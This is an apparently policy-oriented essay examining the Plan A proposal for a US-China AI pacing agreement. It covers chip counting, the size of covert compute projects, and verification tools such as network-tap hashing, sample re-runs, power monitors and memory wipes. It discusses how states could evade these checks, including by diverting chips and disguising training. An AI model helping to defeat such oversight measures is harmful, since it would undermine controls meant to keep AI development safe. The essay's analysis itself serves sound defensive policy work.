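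Dismantling would cost more than Plan A, because the world would give up both the growth the authors expect in the 2030s and most of the chip industry. The proposer replied that Plan A would also frighten investors, and guessed that announcing it would cause a stock market crash 30 to 50% as large as the one dismantling would cause. If alignment proved easier than people feared, the world would still have to wait a decade or more for new chips after dismantling.

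As a less drastic option, Davidson suggests keeping the existing chips, banning new chips and fabs, and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Governments could allow more chips later if this proved too dangerous, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that the economy had come to depend on. The drawback is that better algorithms, unlike new chips, leak to secret projects. He leans towards starting this way but isn't sure it is safer.

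Nobody has worked out either alternative in as much detail as Plan A. The Plan S branch's author said he had gone into less depth there and left its ending ambiguous. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, posted the day after the scenario came out, Larsen (2026) asked others to write full scenarios for competing plans.

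## Finding and counting the chips

Every limit in Plan A depends on each government knowing where the other's chips are. A limit on what companies may train does little if many of the chips are in an undeclared building. The plan therefore begins by counting the chips, and the AI Futures Project thinks the count could be nearly complete.

### From the factory to the whitesite

New chips are easier to track, according to Astral Codex Ten, because only a handful of companies design AI chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a handful can manufacture them, including TSMC, Intel and SMIC. All of these companies are in the United States, China, or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The two governments would tell them to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors into the factories to check where each chip goes.

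The list of factories could get longer. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement cited a Reuters report that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine in 2025. The prototype had made no working chips, but Beijing wanted it to by 2028. A new factory in China wouldn't defeat the audit, since chip factories are large and hard to hide, but American auditors would need access to it from the start.

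The chips that already exist are harder to count. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and inspectors can trace many of the others through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and their customers. Once both governments are confident in the count, they move the chips to licensed data centres called whitesites, which the other side's auditors may inspect.

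| Check | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | How many chips each country admits to having, and where | Anything the country chooses to leave out |
| Whitesite inspections | Whether the declared chips are there and stay there | Chips that never arrived |
| Factory audits | How many new chips exist and who received them | Chips made before the auditors came |
| Production and sales records | Who bought the older chips | Resales, false buyers and lost paperwork |
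| Intelligence | Undeclared sites | Small sites, or sites that look like something else |

Little of this is new. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already proposed inspecting data centres and chip factories. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), made deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concluded that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

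These three documents give good reason to think inspectors could keep track of chips they have already found. Finding the rest is harder, and the evidence on that is less encouraging.

### How well outsiders can count today

Smuggling into China is a real-world test of what sales records can reveal. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and news investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at 660,000, or about 3% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

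The estimate's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or about 6% of the world's compute at the time, but Plan A requires leaving no more than 1.5% unaccounted for.

Researchers who have only public information can't count even legal chip sales to China precisely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign companies at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Its analysts are more confident in this estimate than in those for other categories of Chinese compute, because the sellers are public companies that file accounts.

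Epoch AI also uses satellite images to map large data centres, and estimates how many chips each one runs from clues such as the turbines that power it. By November 2025 its map covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined sites in the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and noted that nobody had published a basic assessment of what such imagery can and can't show.

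Inspectors under Plan A would have large advantages over these researchers. They could read private order books, visit the buildings and call on the intelligence agencies of a major power. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that those agencies start developing their own ways to monitor AI compute without waiting for a treaty.

But the inspectors would also face a stronger opponent than the smugglers who have had to hide chips from American export officials, because a government that wanted to cheat could use its ministries, police and state companies to hide them. We therefore can't infer from past smuggling how many chips would go missing under Plan A. Past smuggling does show that hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents can change hands without leaving a clear record when nobody is auditing the trade closely.

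### Where the 98.5% comes from

An Astral Codex Ten post reports that the project expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. The post then concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips were in whitesites. These are different claims, because China has only a small part of the world's chips.

*Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, estimates how much compute China could obtain for a covert project, meaning AI development on chips hidden from the other party. A reader quoted its main result under Larsen's post on further work. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both governments acted competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly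 0.5% of the world's compute according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors.

Together, those two figures imply a world total of about 300 million H100-equivalents. In the scenario, before the deal, China has 8% of the world's compute, or about 24 million H100-equivalents. The table shows how much compute would remain hidden under each estimate.

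| Estimate | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents | Compared with China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's chips | 0.12% | 360,000 | 1.5% |
| Supplement, low end | 0.1% | 300,000 | 1.3% |
| Supplement, median | 0.5% | 1.5 million | 6% |
| Supplement, high end | 1.4% | 4.2 million | 18% |

On the median estimate, American inspectors would account for about 94% of China's chips. They would reach 98.5% only near the optimistic end of the range the project thinks likely. As a share of the world's chips, however, 98.5% is cautious, since it is close to the supplement's worst case, which is probably where the number comes from.

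The quoted result assumes, among other things, that the US carries out the plan's policies well. It also depends on warning time, since a government that started preparing three years before the deal could presumably hide more than one that started a year before. That makes an early chip registry, of the kind Marsh proposed, more valuable than it looks, because records made before anyone expects a treaty are harder to falsify afterwards.

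The estimate would count a diversion as successful even if American intelligence strongly suspected a hidden site but had no unambiguous evidence of it. A president might act on that suspicion, or might not want to risk the whole agreement over it.

Combining the checks also works as well as it appears to only if their errors are independent. Suppose sales records miss one chip in eight, and a search of buildings and power use also misses one in eight. If the errors were independent, only one chip in 64, or about 1.6%, would escape both. But a government hiding chips would choose ones with poor records and put them where searches were weakest, so the same chips would tend to escape both checks. Estimates of accidental losses are therefore little help in predicting how many chips a government could hide.

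On the other hand, the 1.5 million figure covers only what China could divert at the start. One of the authors added in the discussion that it doesn't allow for detection later. A covert project has to stay hidden for years while it draws power, employs people and replaces broken equipment. If each year brought a 10% chance of discovery, the chance over ten years would be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Larsen writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. He lists covert projects among the subjects where more research could most improve the plan.

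### How far a covert project could get

Suppose the declared chips, 98.5% of the total, could complete some training run in three months. The hidden 1.5% would need

(98.5 / 1.5) × 3 months ≈ 197 months,

or about 16 years, if algorithms stood still. They won't, because even under Plan A researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less compute. If the compute required halves every *d* years, and the hidden project can use each improvement at once, a run that would have taken *W* years takes

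*d* × log₂(1 + 0.69 *W* / *d*) years.

| Compute needed for the run | With 1.5% of world compute | With 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 16 years | 50 years |
| Halves every 5 years | 9 years | 15 years |
| Halves every 2 years | 5.5 years | 8 years |
| Halves every year | 3.6 years | 5 years |

A real project would take somewhat longer, because it would probably have to restart the run to use a new method, but the pattern would be the same. Hiding a third as many chips delays the project by less than two years when algorithms improve quickly, and by six years or more when they improve slowly. The inspectors' count therefore delays the project much more if regulators also manage to slow algorithmic progress.

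The example also makes hidden chips look weaker than they are, because nobody trains a model on all the world's chips. Three months of the whole world's compute in 2029 would be nearly 10^30 operations, about a hundred times OpenBrain's 10^28-operation training run in *AI 2027*. At 40% of full speed, the supplement's median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform 10^28 operations in

10^28 / (1.5 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.7 × 10^7 seconds,

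or a little over six months. A covert project could certainly train a powerful model. It would be short of compute for the thousands of experiments, and the armies of AI researchers, that it would need to get from there to superintelligence.

Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. In the scenario, about half of the world's compute goes to AI research, so the covert project has a hundredth of what the open companies would have used. A hundredfold cut is two tenfold cuts, so the explosion would be 6 × 6 = 36 times slower. If it would have taken one year, it would now take 36, or between 12 and 64 across Larsen's range.

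Leaks shorten this. With published research, 67% of the progress in algorithms and data reaches covert projects. *Five counterintuitive insights* adds about 10% of the progress from training compute, because a thief who steals a finished model also gets the benefit of the compute that went into it. If each source accounts for half of all progress, the total is

0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38%.

If the covert project had to do only the remaining 62% itself, the time needed would fall from 36 years to about 22, and the range would become 8 to 40. This crude calculation fits the AI Futures Project's conclusion, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

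The scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project is less reassuring than the calculation. It assumes only about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents. A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion worked out that the project would reach superintelligence around 2044, and asked why it should take more than ten years to finish what had been one year's work. One author replied that the main reason was the shortage of compute. The simple rule implies an even longer time for a project that small, so in the full model the project presumably gains more from a decade of published research.

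A reader of Larsen's post raised a different worry. By some estimates, an H100 performs about as many operations per second as a human brain, so 1.5 million of them could run more than a million minds, many faster than a human, if algorithms were as efficient as the brain. One of the authors replied that Plan A restricts algorithms for this reason. That answers the worry only if nobody discovers such an algorithm, which counting chips can't ensure.

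*Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20%. Although that is high for a plan whose inspectors are supposed to find nearly everything, it seems reasonable if scarce compute could slow a covert project by as little as Larsen's lower bound, which would let it succeed in about eight years.

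### Why the count gets weaker with time

The project doesn't expect to rely on counting chips for much more than a decade. Chips and algorithms are improving, so a dangerous model that needs a city-sized data centre today might one day need only the hardware of a university laboratory. Astral Codex Ten argues that any agreement would then have to depend on trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

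The large number of chips built under Plan A also makes the auditors' job harder. To rule out 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents in a world with 300 million, auditors must account for 99.5% of the total. With ten thousand times as much compute by 2040, they would have to account for 99.99995% to rule out the same number. Factory audits make this easier, because auditors see every new chip from the day it is made. But diverting one part in two million of the new supply would double the hidden stock.

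Chip wear makes a covert project easier to detect. If AI chips last only about five years, a project that needs 15 or 20 years must replace its chips several times and get each replacement past the factory auditors.

The authors expect that by 2040 there will be better tools than counting chips. One of them wrote that the governments in the scenario are by then very confident that no covert project exists, because they have lie detectors and ways to inspect AI work without exposing its secrets. Neither works well enough today, so the plan depends on at least one becoming good enough before the chip count stops being useful.

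### Phones, laptops and scattered chips

A government might also try to avoid the inspectors by linking ordinary devices together. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander reports the project's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, or hundreds of millions of devices. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, but not in secret.

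Consumer chips are a poor substitute for AI chips because training needs a lot of memory and constant, fast communication between processors. The largest successful decentralised training run, with chips in different places, reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Companies and governments short of AI chips already have strong reasons to make scattered hardware work, so the small scale of the largest run is fairly good evidence that this is difficult.

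Training a model on a hidden network of devices could become easier as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, a network that needs 5–10% of the world's devices today would need less than 1% in four years and about 0.01% in ten. At that point it would be a few hundred thousand devices, which would be much easier to hide. But they would be training a model that was at the frontier ten years earlier, which may or may not be dangerous, and Plan A tries to make algorithms improve more slowly than this.

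Under the plan, if production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice its present level, governments might cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or require phone and laptop chips that can't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and sooner if AI causes an economic boom. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but devices might cost more until manufacturers redesigned their chips.

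### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors can physically check chips only where they are allowed to go. Chips elsewhere, including those that American companies export now, could report their own locations.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind. Customers choose whether to install it, and it works out roughly where a chip is from the time that messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away:

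200 km/ms × 10 ms / 2 = 1,000 km.

An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. Real networks are slower and less direct than the ideal, so the method is about as accurate as other internet services that guess a user's location. It can often show which country a chip is in, but not which building.

That is useful for export controls, where regulators want to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia has ended up in China. It is much less useful for Plan A, because inspectors at a whitesite can count the chips directly, and a chip in a covert project wouldn't respond to messages. If a registered chip stopped responding, investigators would have a reason to look for it, but they wouldn't know where to look.

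Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would have the Commerce Department require location checks on export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law. A mandate would fix the main weakness of Nvidia's tool, which is that a smuggler wouldn't choose to install it, but it wouldn't affect the many older chips already in use.

The executive branch has gone further on paperwork requirements. According to Alexander, rules the Trump administration adopted in January 2026 require chipmakers to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, certify the physical security of the sites, and have an outside laboratory test each chip's performance. The rules were part of a policy of selling certain chips to China, so they fall well short of a general registry, but they would give auditors much better sales records than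 Epoch AI had. IFP still recommends that Congress and the Commerce Department close the remaining gaps in the chip controls.

### Would a chip registry become a surveillance state?

After Plan A came out, several critics called its chip rules an Orwellian dystopia or a "global panopticon". They reasoned that governments required to know where every AI chip is and what it is doing will end up watching everyone who uses a computer.

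Alexander replies that the rules would apply to an industry, not the public. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, so hardly anyone owns one privately. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would have to be secure against hackers. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

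Alexander compares this with American rules for drugs such as Xanax, under which manufacturers and pharmacies also have to register and submit to inspection. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs $14 and most people never notice the rules. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how annoying its regulations are. He expects prices to rise by a few percent, while the cost of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year.

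This is a convincing description of the rules Plan A would begin with, but the drug comparison also helps the critics. Registering pharmacies is the mild part of American drug policy, and the raids and searches Alexander mentions come from the effort to stop people who don't register. A chip regime also involves both registration and enforcement against those who evade it. Plan A mostly aims that enforcement at governments, and *Five counterintuitive insights* explicitly rejects surveillance of researchers as a way to stop algorithms from leaking. But a government that feared a hidden project might not respect that limit.

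The critics' best argument is that inspecting a few factories and large data centres may not be enough in later years, because it works only while dangerous AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. If a university laboratory could train such an AI, governments would have to watch universities, and eventually perhaps households. Alexander concedes in his introduction to the plan that entirely stopping the trend towards needing fewer chips "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". The project proposes finishing the alignment work before training becomes that easy. If alignment takes longer than expected, governments would have to choose between more intrusive enforcement and a weaker agreement.

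A government might also adopt only the parts of the plan that increase its power. Plan A bans new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and eventually gives both governments the ability to halt the chips in any data centre. Its requirement to publish research is meant to offset this. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would pass the ban and leave out the publication rule. A chip registry would not prevent this, and a complete list of the country's AI chips would make it easier for the government to control who may use them.

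He replies that doing without the plan also threatens freedom. He expects an unregulated race to leave one company, or one company and its government, with most of the world's AI. He also points out that banks already report suspicious payments and that OpenAI staff already review some users' conversations for signs of violence, whereas Plan A would stop consumer AI services from keeping such data. The strength of his reply depends on how likely a race is to concentrate control of AI in this way. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology has no reason to accept even a mild registry to prevent such concentration.

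Alexander doesn't want governments to impose the full rules until the danger is much clearer, which in the scenario happens in 2028 or 2029. Until then he favours cheap, reversible steps. But the covert-project estimate assumes that the US prepares well, and records made after Beijing starts diverting chips would be of limited use. So the registry, at least, would have to be set up before most people were convinced it was needed.

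## Checking what declared chips are doing

An auditor who counts the chips learns where they are, but not what they are computing. A data centre used to answer customers' questions can contain the same hardware as one used to train a forbidden model, and an inspector can learn almost nothing about the program a server is running by looking at it.

The auditor could find out what the chips are doing by reading everything on the machines, but this would expose the owner's model weights and its customers' conversations. Under Plan A, companies keep both secret even though they publish most of their research. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the owner is following the rules, without seeing the data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that methods that are both trusted and confidential could help keep an AI arms race from escalating.

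### What an auditor has to establish

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a technical note from a hardware engineering firm that builds prototypes for this purpose, divides the task into correctness and completeness. Correctness means that the declared work is what the owner says it is, and completeness means that the chips aren't doing anything else. An accountant checking a company's books faces the same two problems, since the entries must be genuine and there must be no second set of books.

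How hard it is to check what declared chips are doing depends on the rule. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two kinds of check. Inference-only verification confirms that chips run only approved models, as in the data centres Marsh wanted to convert. Training verification confirms that a training run stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui considers training verification arguably harder, but it would let some training continue.

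Researchers have proposed several ways to collect the evidence.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What the auditor learns | What each side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps and hashing | All traffic between a cluster and the outside world | Fingerprints of the traffic, but not its content | Auditor: every cable has a tap. Owner: the taps send out only fingerprints |
| Re-running samples | Recorded prompts and replies, and the model | Whether the declared model produced those replies | Auditor: the computers that repeat the work. Owner: those computers can't leak what they see |
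| Power sensors | The current that the chips draw | Whether the chips are doing the declared kind of work | Auditor: the sensor and the reference recording. Owner: the readings reveal little about its methods |
| Memory checks | Random data that fills the memory | Whether there is room for anything undeclared | Auditor: the timing and the inventory of memory. Owner: the checking device does nothing else |
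| Limits on links | The cabling and a cap on network speed | That racks can't exchange data fast enough for ordinary training | Auditor: the inspectors and the speed limiter. Owner: very little |
| Cryptographic proofs | A fingerprint of the model, and a reply | That this model produced this reply | Both: the mathematics and the software |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Activity in or around the chip | Whatever the device reports, such as which software is running | Both: the device's design, factory and secret keys |

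Guards, interviews and whistleblower programmes would supplement all of these.

### Recording the traffic and re-running samples

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every cable that carries data between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. Each tap copies the passing traffic and computes a hash of it, a short string that works as a fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash.

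A check would then go as follows:

1. The tap sends its hashes to the auditor, and the owner keeps the traffic itself.
2. The owner writes a manifest that labels each stretch of traffic, for example as a customer's prompt and the model's reply.
3. Days or months later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The owner feeds the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers, which confirm that it produces the same hashes.
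5. Those computers run the declared model on the recorded prompt and compare the result with the recorded reply.

The owner can't alter a record after learning which ones the auditor has picked, because the auditor already holds the hashes. The owner fails the check if it can't supply the data or if the data doesn't match the hashes. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different reply, the declaration may have been false or the equipment may have failed, and someone has to investigate.

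Re-running a model is only useful if it gives the same answer each time. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, so doing the same sums in a different order can change the answer. A research system called Verde fixes the order and has produced bit-for-bit identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chip. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already train models in a repeatable way. Thinking Machines reports a 5% loss of performance, and DeepSeek describes its loss as minimal.

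### How many records to check

Random checks of records work like random checks of new chips. If a share *f* of the records is false and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If one record in 1,000 is false and the auditor checks 3,000, the chance is 1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%.

| Share of records that are false | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
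|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so 3,000 checks work as well on a billion records as on a million. This is why a small group of computers can audit a very large data centre. Checks also accumulate over time. If 0.01% of records are false, an auditor making 1,000 checks a day has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them within a month.

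In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects auditors to screen millions of workloads a day. Even if hardware faults spoiled only one honest record in a million, auditors would see at least one unexplained mismatch every day. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but always accepting "malfunction" as an explanation would deter nobody. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the ordinary error rate first and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

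### Power, memory and the links between machines

Re-running samples can show that the recorded work was genuine, but completeness also requires evidence about the chips themselves.

Electricity use is one source of evidence. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a coil around the supply cable of a GPU, the type of processor used for AI, and recorded 23.4 hours of its current during idle time, training and inference. He fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone, so the model didn't need examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including training he disguised in five different ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of one kind of disguised training, with a median delay of three seconds.

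The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with a monitor on each of 100,000 chips would have

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour,

or about three a second. The true rate is very uncertain, since Kimpson saw only one alarm. Auditors could also ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips behaved oddly together, but nobody has yet shown how well that works. The method also needs an accurate recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which any auditor would notice. Other errors in the recording can go unnoticed, so inspectors would have to supervise it.

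A memory check tests whether a machine has room for an undeclared model. The auditor's device fills the machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it and times the answers. If the answers are correct and fast enough, the machine has no room left. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a few hundred chips, and hours for their solid-state drives. In Amodo's first test, however, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. One of Plan A's authors has suggested keeping the drives outside the racks, which might cut the time to under an hour.

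Auditors could also make training impractical by slowing the links between racks. During ordinary training, racks exchange updates about as large as the model itself every few seconds. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, and each rack may send 10 megabytes a second. One update would then take

10^12 / 10^7 = 10^5 seconds,

or 28 hours. A rack that answers questions barely notices such a limit, because even 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at about four bytes each, come to only 0.4 megabytes. Generating video would need a looser limit. It isn't clear how much slower training would really become, since there has been little research on training large models over such slow links. But this option has the great advantage that the owner doesn't have to reveal any secrets.

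### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A cryptographic proof could replace the re-run. The owner publishes a hash of its model and later proves mathematically that this model produced a particular reply, without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such system, FlashProve, and suggests that these proofs could help check whether companies comply with rules on pacing.

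The usual objection is that proofs take too much computing, and random sampling partly addresses this. If a proof takes a million times as much computing as the original reply, and the owner sets aside 0.1% of its chips for proofs, it can prove one in every billion tokens, the word fragments that models produce. An auditor who chose those tokens at random would probably catch an owner who had falsified a few billion tokens, which might be good enough. But if each proof also has to cover the 10,000 or so tokens that came before, the owner can prove only one in ten trillion, and ten trillion tokens is roughly as much text as a large model trains on. The approach therefore needs proofs that take much less computing, which is why FlashProve could matter.

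Even if the proofs added no computing overhead, they would show only that a particular model had correctly computed a reply, not what the rest of the data centre was doing.

### What Plan A chooses

The AI Futures Project's *Verification Plan*, a supplement to *AI 2040*, proposes starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. Inspectors would remove the fast network that connects the racks and limit the speed of the ordinary one. The remaining chips could run only approved models with approved software. Taps would record the traffic, and the auditor would re-run samples on computers it trusts. Memory wipes would be a further safeguard. The group set cryptographic proofs aside because they would take too much computation, though one author later said he had overlooked how much sampling reduces that computation.

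Astral Codex Ten estimates that this technology could be ready in one to two years. Counting from July 2026, when the scenario came out, it would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028, at least half a year before the scenario's 2029 deal.

Inference-only checks suit Plan A's six-month freeze on large-scale research, but once the freeze ends, auditors would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training. Tools for that harder task would therefore need to be ready within a year or so of the inference-only checks, a problem the estimate doesn't reflect. This timetable supports Lui's warning against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only checks, though Lui doesn't want researchers to stop working on them.

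Plan A has some protection here because its research is public. An agreement that adopted the chip inspections without the publication rule would depend much more on training verification.

### MIRI's low-trust alternative

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, designed his system for a harder case, in which the owner and the auditor are rival states with the best hackers in the world, each government colludes with all its companies, and neither side wants to publish anything.

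Only the auditor has to trust Plan A's replay computers, but an owner would worry about what they might leak. If physical isolation limited leaks to one kilobit a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a 100-kilobyte description of a new algorithm could leak in 13 minutes. This matters less under Plan A, where companies publish their algorithms anyway. If two governments wanted to keep their algorithms secret, this risk could be enough to rule out the whole approach.

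Cankaya proposes running the same check on three small clusters, supplied separately by the owner, the auditor and a third party, with parts from different suppliers. All three sit in a sealed room inside the owner's data centre, where each receives the same records and repeats the same calculation. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and it contains as little information as possible, for example only that the sample passed. The room might hold as few as three racks, so guarding it closely would be practical.

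The network taps work on the same principle. The auditor supplies a tap, and a glass splitter sends the owner a copy of everything the tap emits. The owner recomputes the hashes and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. The only parts that both sides must be able to inspect are simple optical ones, such as the splitter, two fused strands of glass that an engineer can check with a microscope.

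Each side may not trust even its own AI chips for a job this sensitive, so the design pairs a fast computer with a very simple one. The simple one sends out the question, keeps the expected answer private and compares it with the reply.

| | Plan A's *Verification Plan* | MIRI's low-trust system |
|---|---|---|
| First goal | Allow inference and prevent training | Identify every individual workload, so that auditors can check almost any rule |
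| Who must trust the replay computers | The auditor | Each side trusts only its own |
| Main defence against undeclared work | Slow links between racks | Sealed groups of a few hundred chips, with taps on every link out |
| Effect on secrets | Small if research is public, serious if it isn't | Auditors see hashes and short verdicts |
| Main difficulty | Training verification must follow quickly | Many parts, and disputes when the machines disagree |

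Both designs add equipment to existing data centres without modifying the chips. Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project and Cankaya both attended a workshop, described in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, where participants mostly agreed on using devices outside the chip and a separate verification cluster. MIRI's design is the better starting point for governments that won't publish their research, but Plan A's is simpler and would probably be ready sooner.

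Cankaya calls his paper a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes. He considers the section on threats underdeveloped and leaves open how to install and power the taps securely.

### The pilots, and what works today

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots that are testing these ideas on real hardware. In one, Amodo is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, using a method called DiFR that compares a reply with a re-run even when the two differ slightly. In the other, a startup called Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment, and publishes the results even when they are bad. The paper gives no measurements from either pilot, so Kimpson's experiment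 on supply current is the best quantitative evidence so far.

The individual parts are at very different stages.

| Part | What exists on real hardware | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps that record traffic for stock exchanges and telephone companies | A tap that hashes at full speed and that both rivals can rely on |
| Re-running | Identical results on several Nvidia chips | Tests on the systems that leading companies use |
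| Power sensors | Kimpson's 23.4 hours of recordings | Tests on whole data centres, with far fewer false alarms |
| Memory checks | A slow and incomplete first wipe | A fast wipe that covers all storage |
| Sealed replay room | Separate components | The complete system |
| Training verification | Early research | A working demonstration |

Cost is unlikely to prevent the use of network taps. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the boundary of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre cost to build, and taps on its internal links about 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million for the boundary taps and $20–150 million for the internal ones.

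The amount of unfinished engineering is more worrying. *Fides*, an open-source testbed for Plan A's traffic-hashing approach, reports that Amodo graded the 17 pieces of engineering the approach needs. Four were active, six had not started, seven were not on track and one was uncertain. These add up to 18, so one of the counts must be wrong. Eleven of the 17 have some part that needs only software, which an outside group could work on now without special hardware.

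On that evidence, one to two years looks like an estimate of how long a well-funded effort would take, and nobody has yet started one on that scale. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* also assumed a serious effort when it estimated a few years. Political support may be growing. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI.

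Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that any such system can be highly reliable against a determined government, although he says he isn't a verification expert. He worries especially about a government using millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses, and he wants AIs everywhere to refuse that work. He also thinks detection that takes several days could come too late. A power monitor can react within seconds, but random sampling may need weeks to find a small share of false records. An agreement that had to catch a sudden breakout would therefore rely mostly on the sensors, which produce the most false alarms.

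### Why devices in the chip will probably miss 2030

Nvidia's H100 and later chips can already produce a signed statement of which software they are running, which is part of what a verification device built into every chip would need. Such a device would seem simpler than all this extra equipment, but Beijing would have to trust that Nvidia, which holds the signing keys, would never help Washington forge a statement.

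Three delays together make it unlikely that before 2030 most of the world's chips could have a version that both governments could trust.

A new AI chip usually takes two to three years to go from design to mass production, so a project started in January 2027 would deliver its first chips in 2029 or 2030.

Establishing trust would take even longer. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. A manufacturer can change a chip's behavior in ways that are nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope, and an AI chip has billions of transistors in which to hide such a change.

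Finally, the old chips would still be there. If the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, as in *AI 2027*, and every new chip carried the device from January 2029, the share of compute without it a year later would be

1 / 2.25 ≈ 44%.

With a July 2029 start, it would be 67%. Governments could switch off the older chips, but would lose about half or more of their computing power.

AI might shorten the design work. It would help less with factory time and even less with trust, because Chinese engineers would have no more reason to trust a chip designed by an American AI than one designed by American engineers. Devices beside the chip, such as the Interlock design, could come sooner because they don't require a new generation of AI chips. The case against having mutually trusted devices inside most of the world's chips by 2030 is therefore strong, but it is much weaker for simple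 devices next to the chips. Cankaya recommends that the field give very low priority to mutually trusted AI chips.

### What an agreement could do in the meantime

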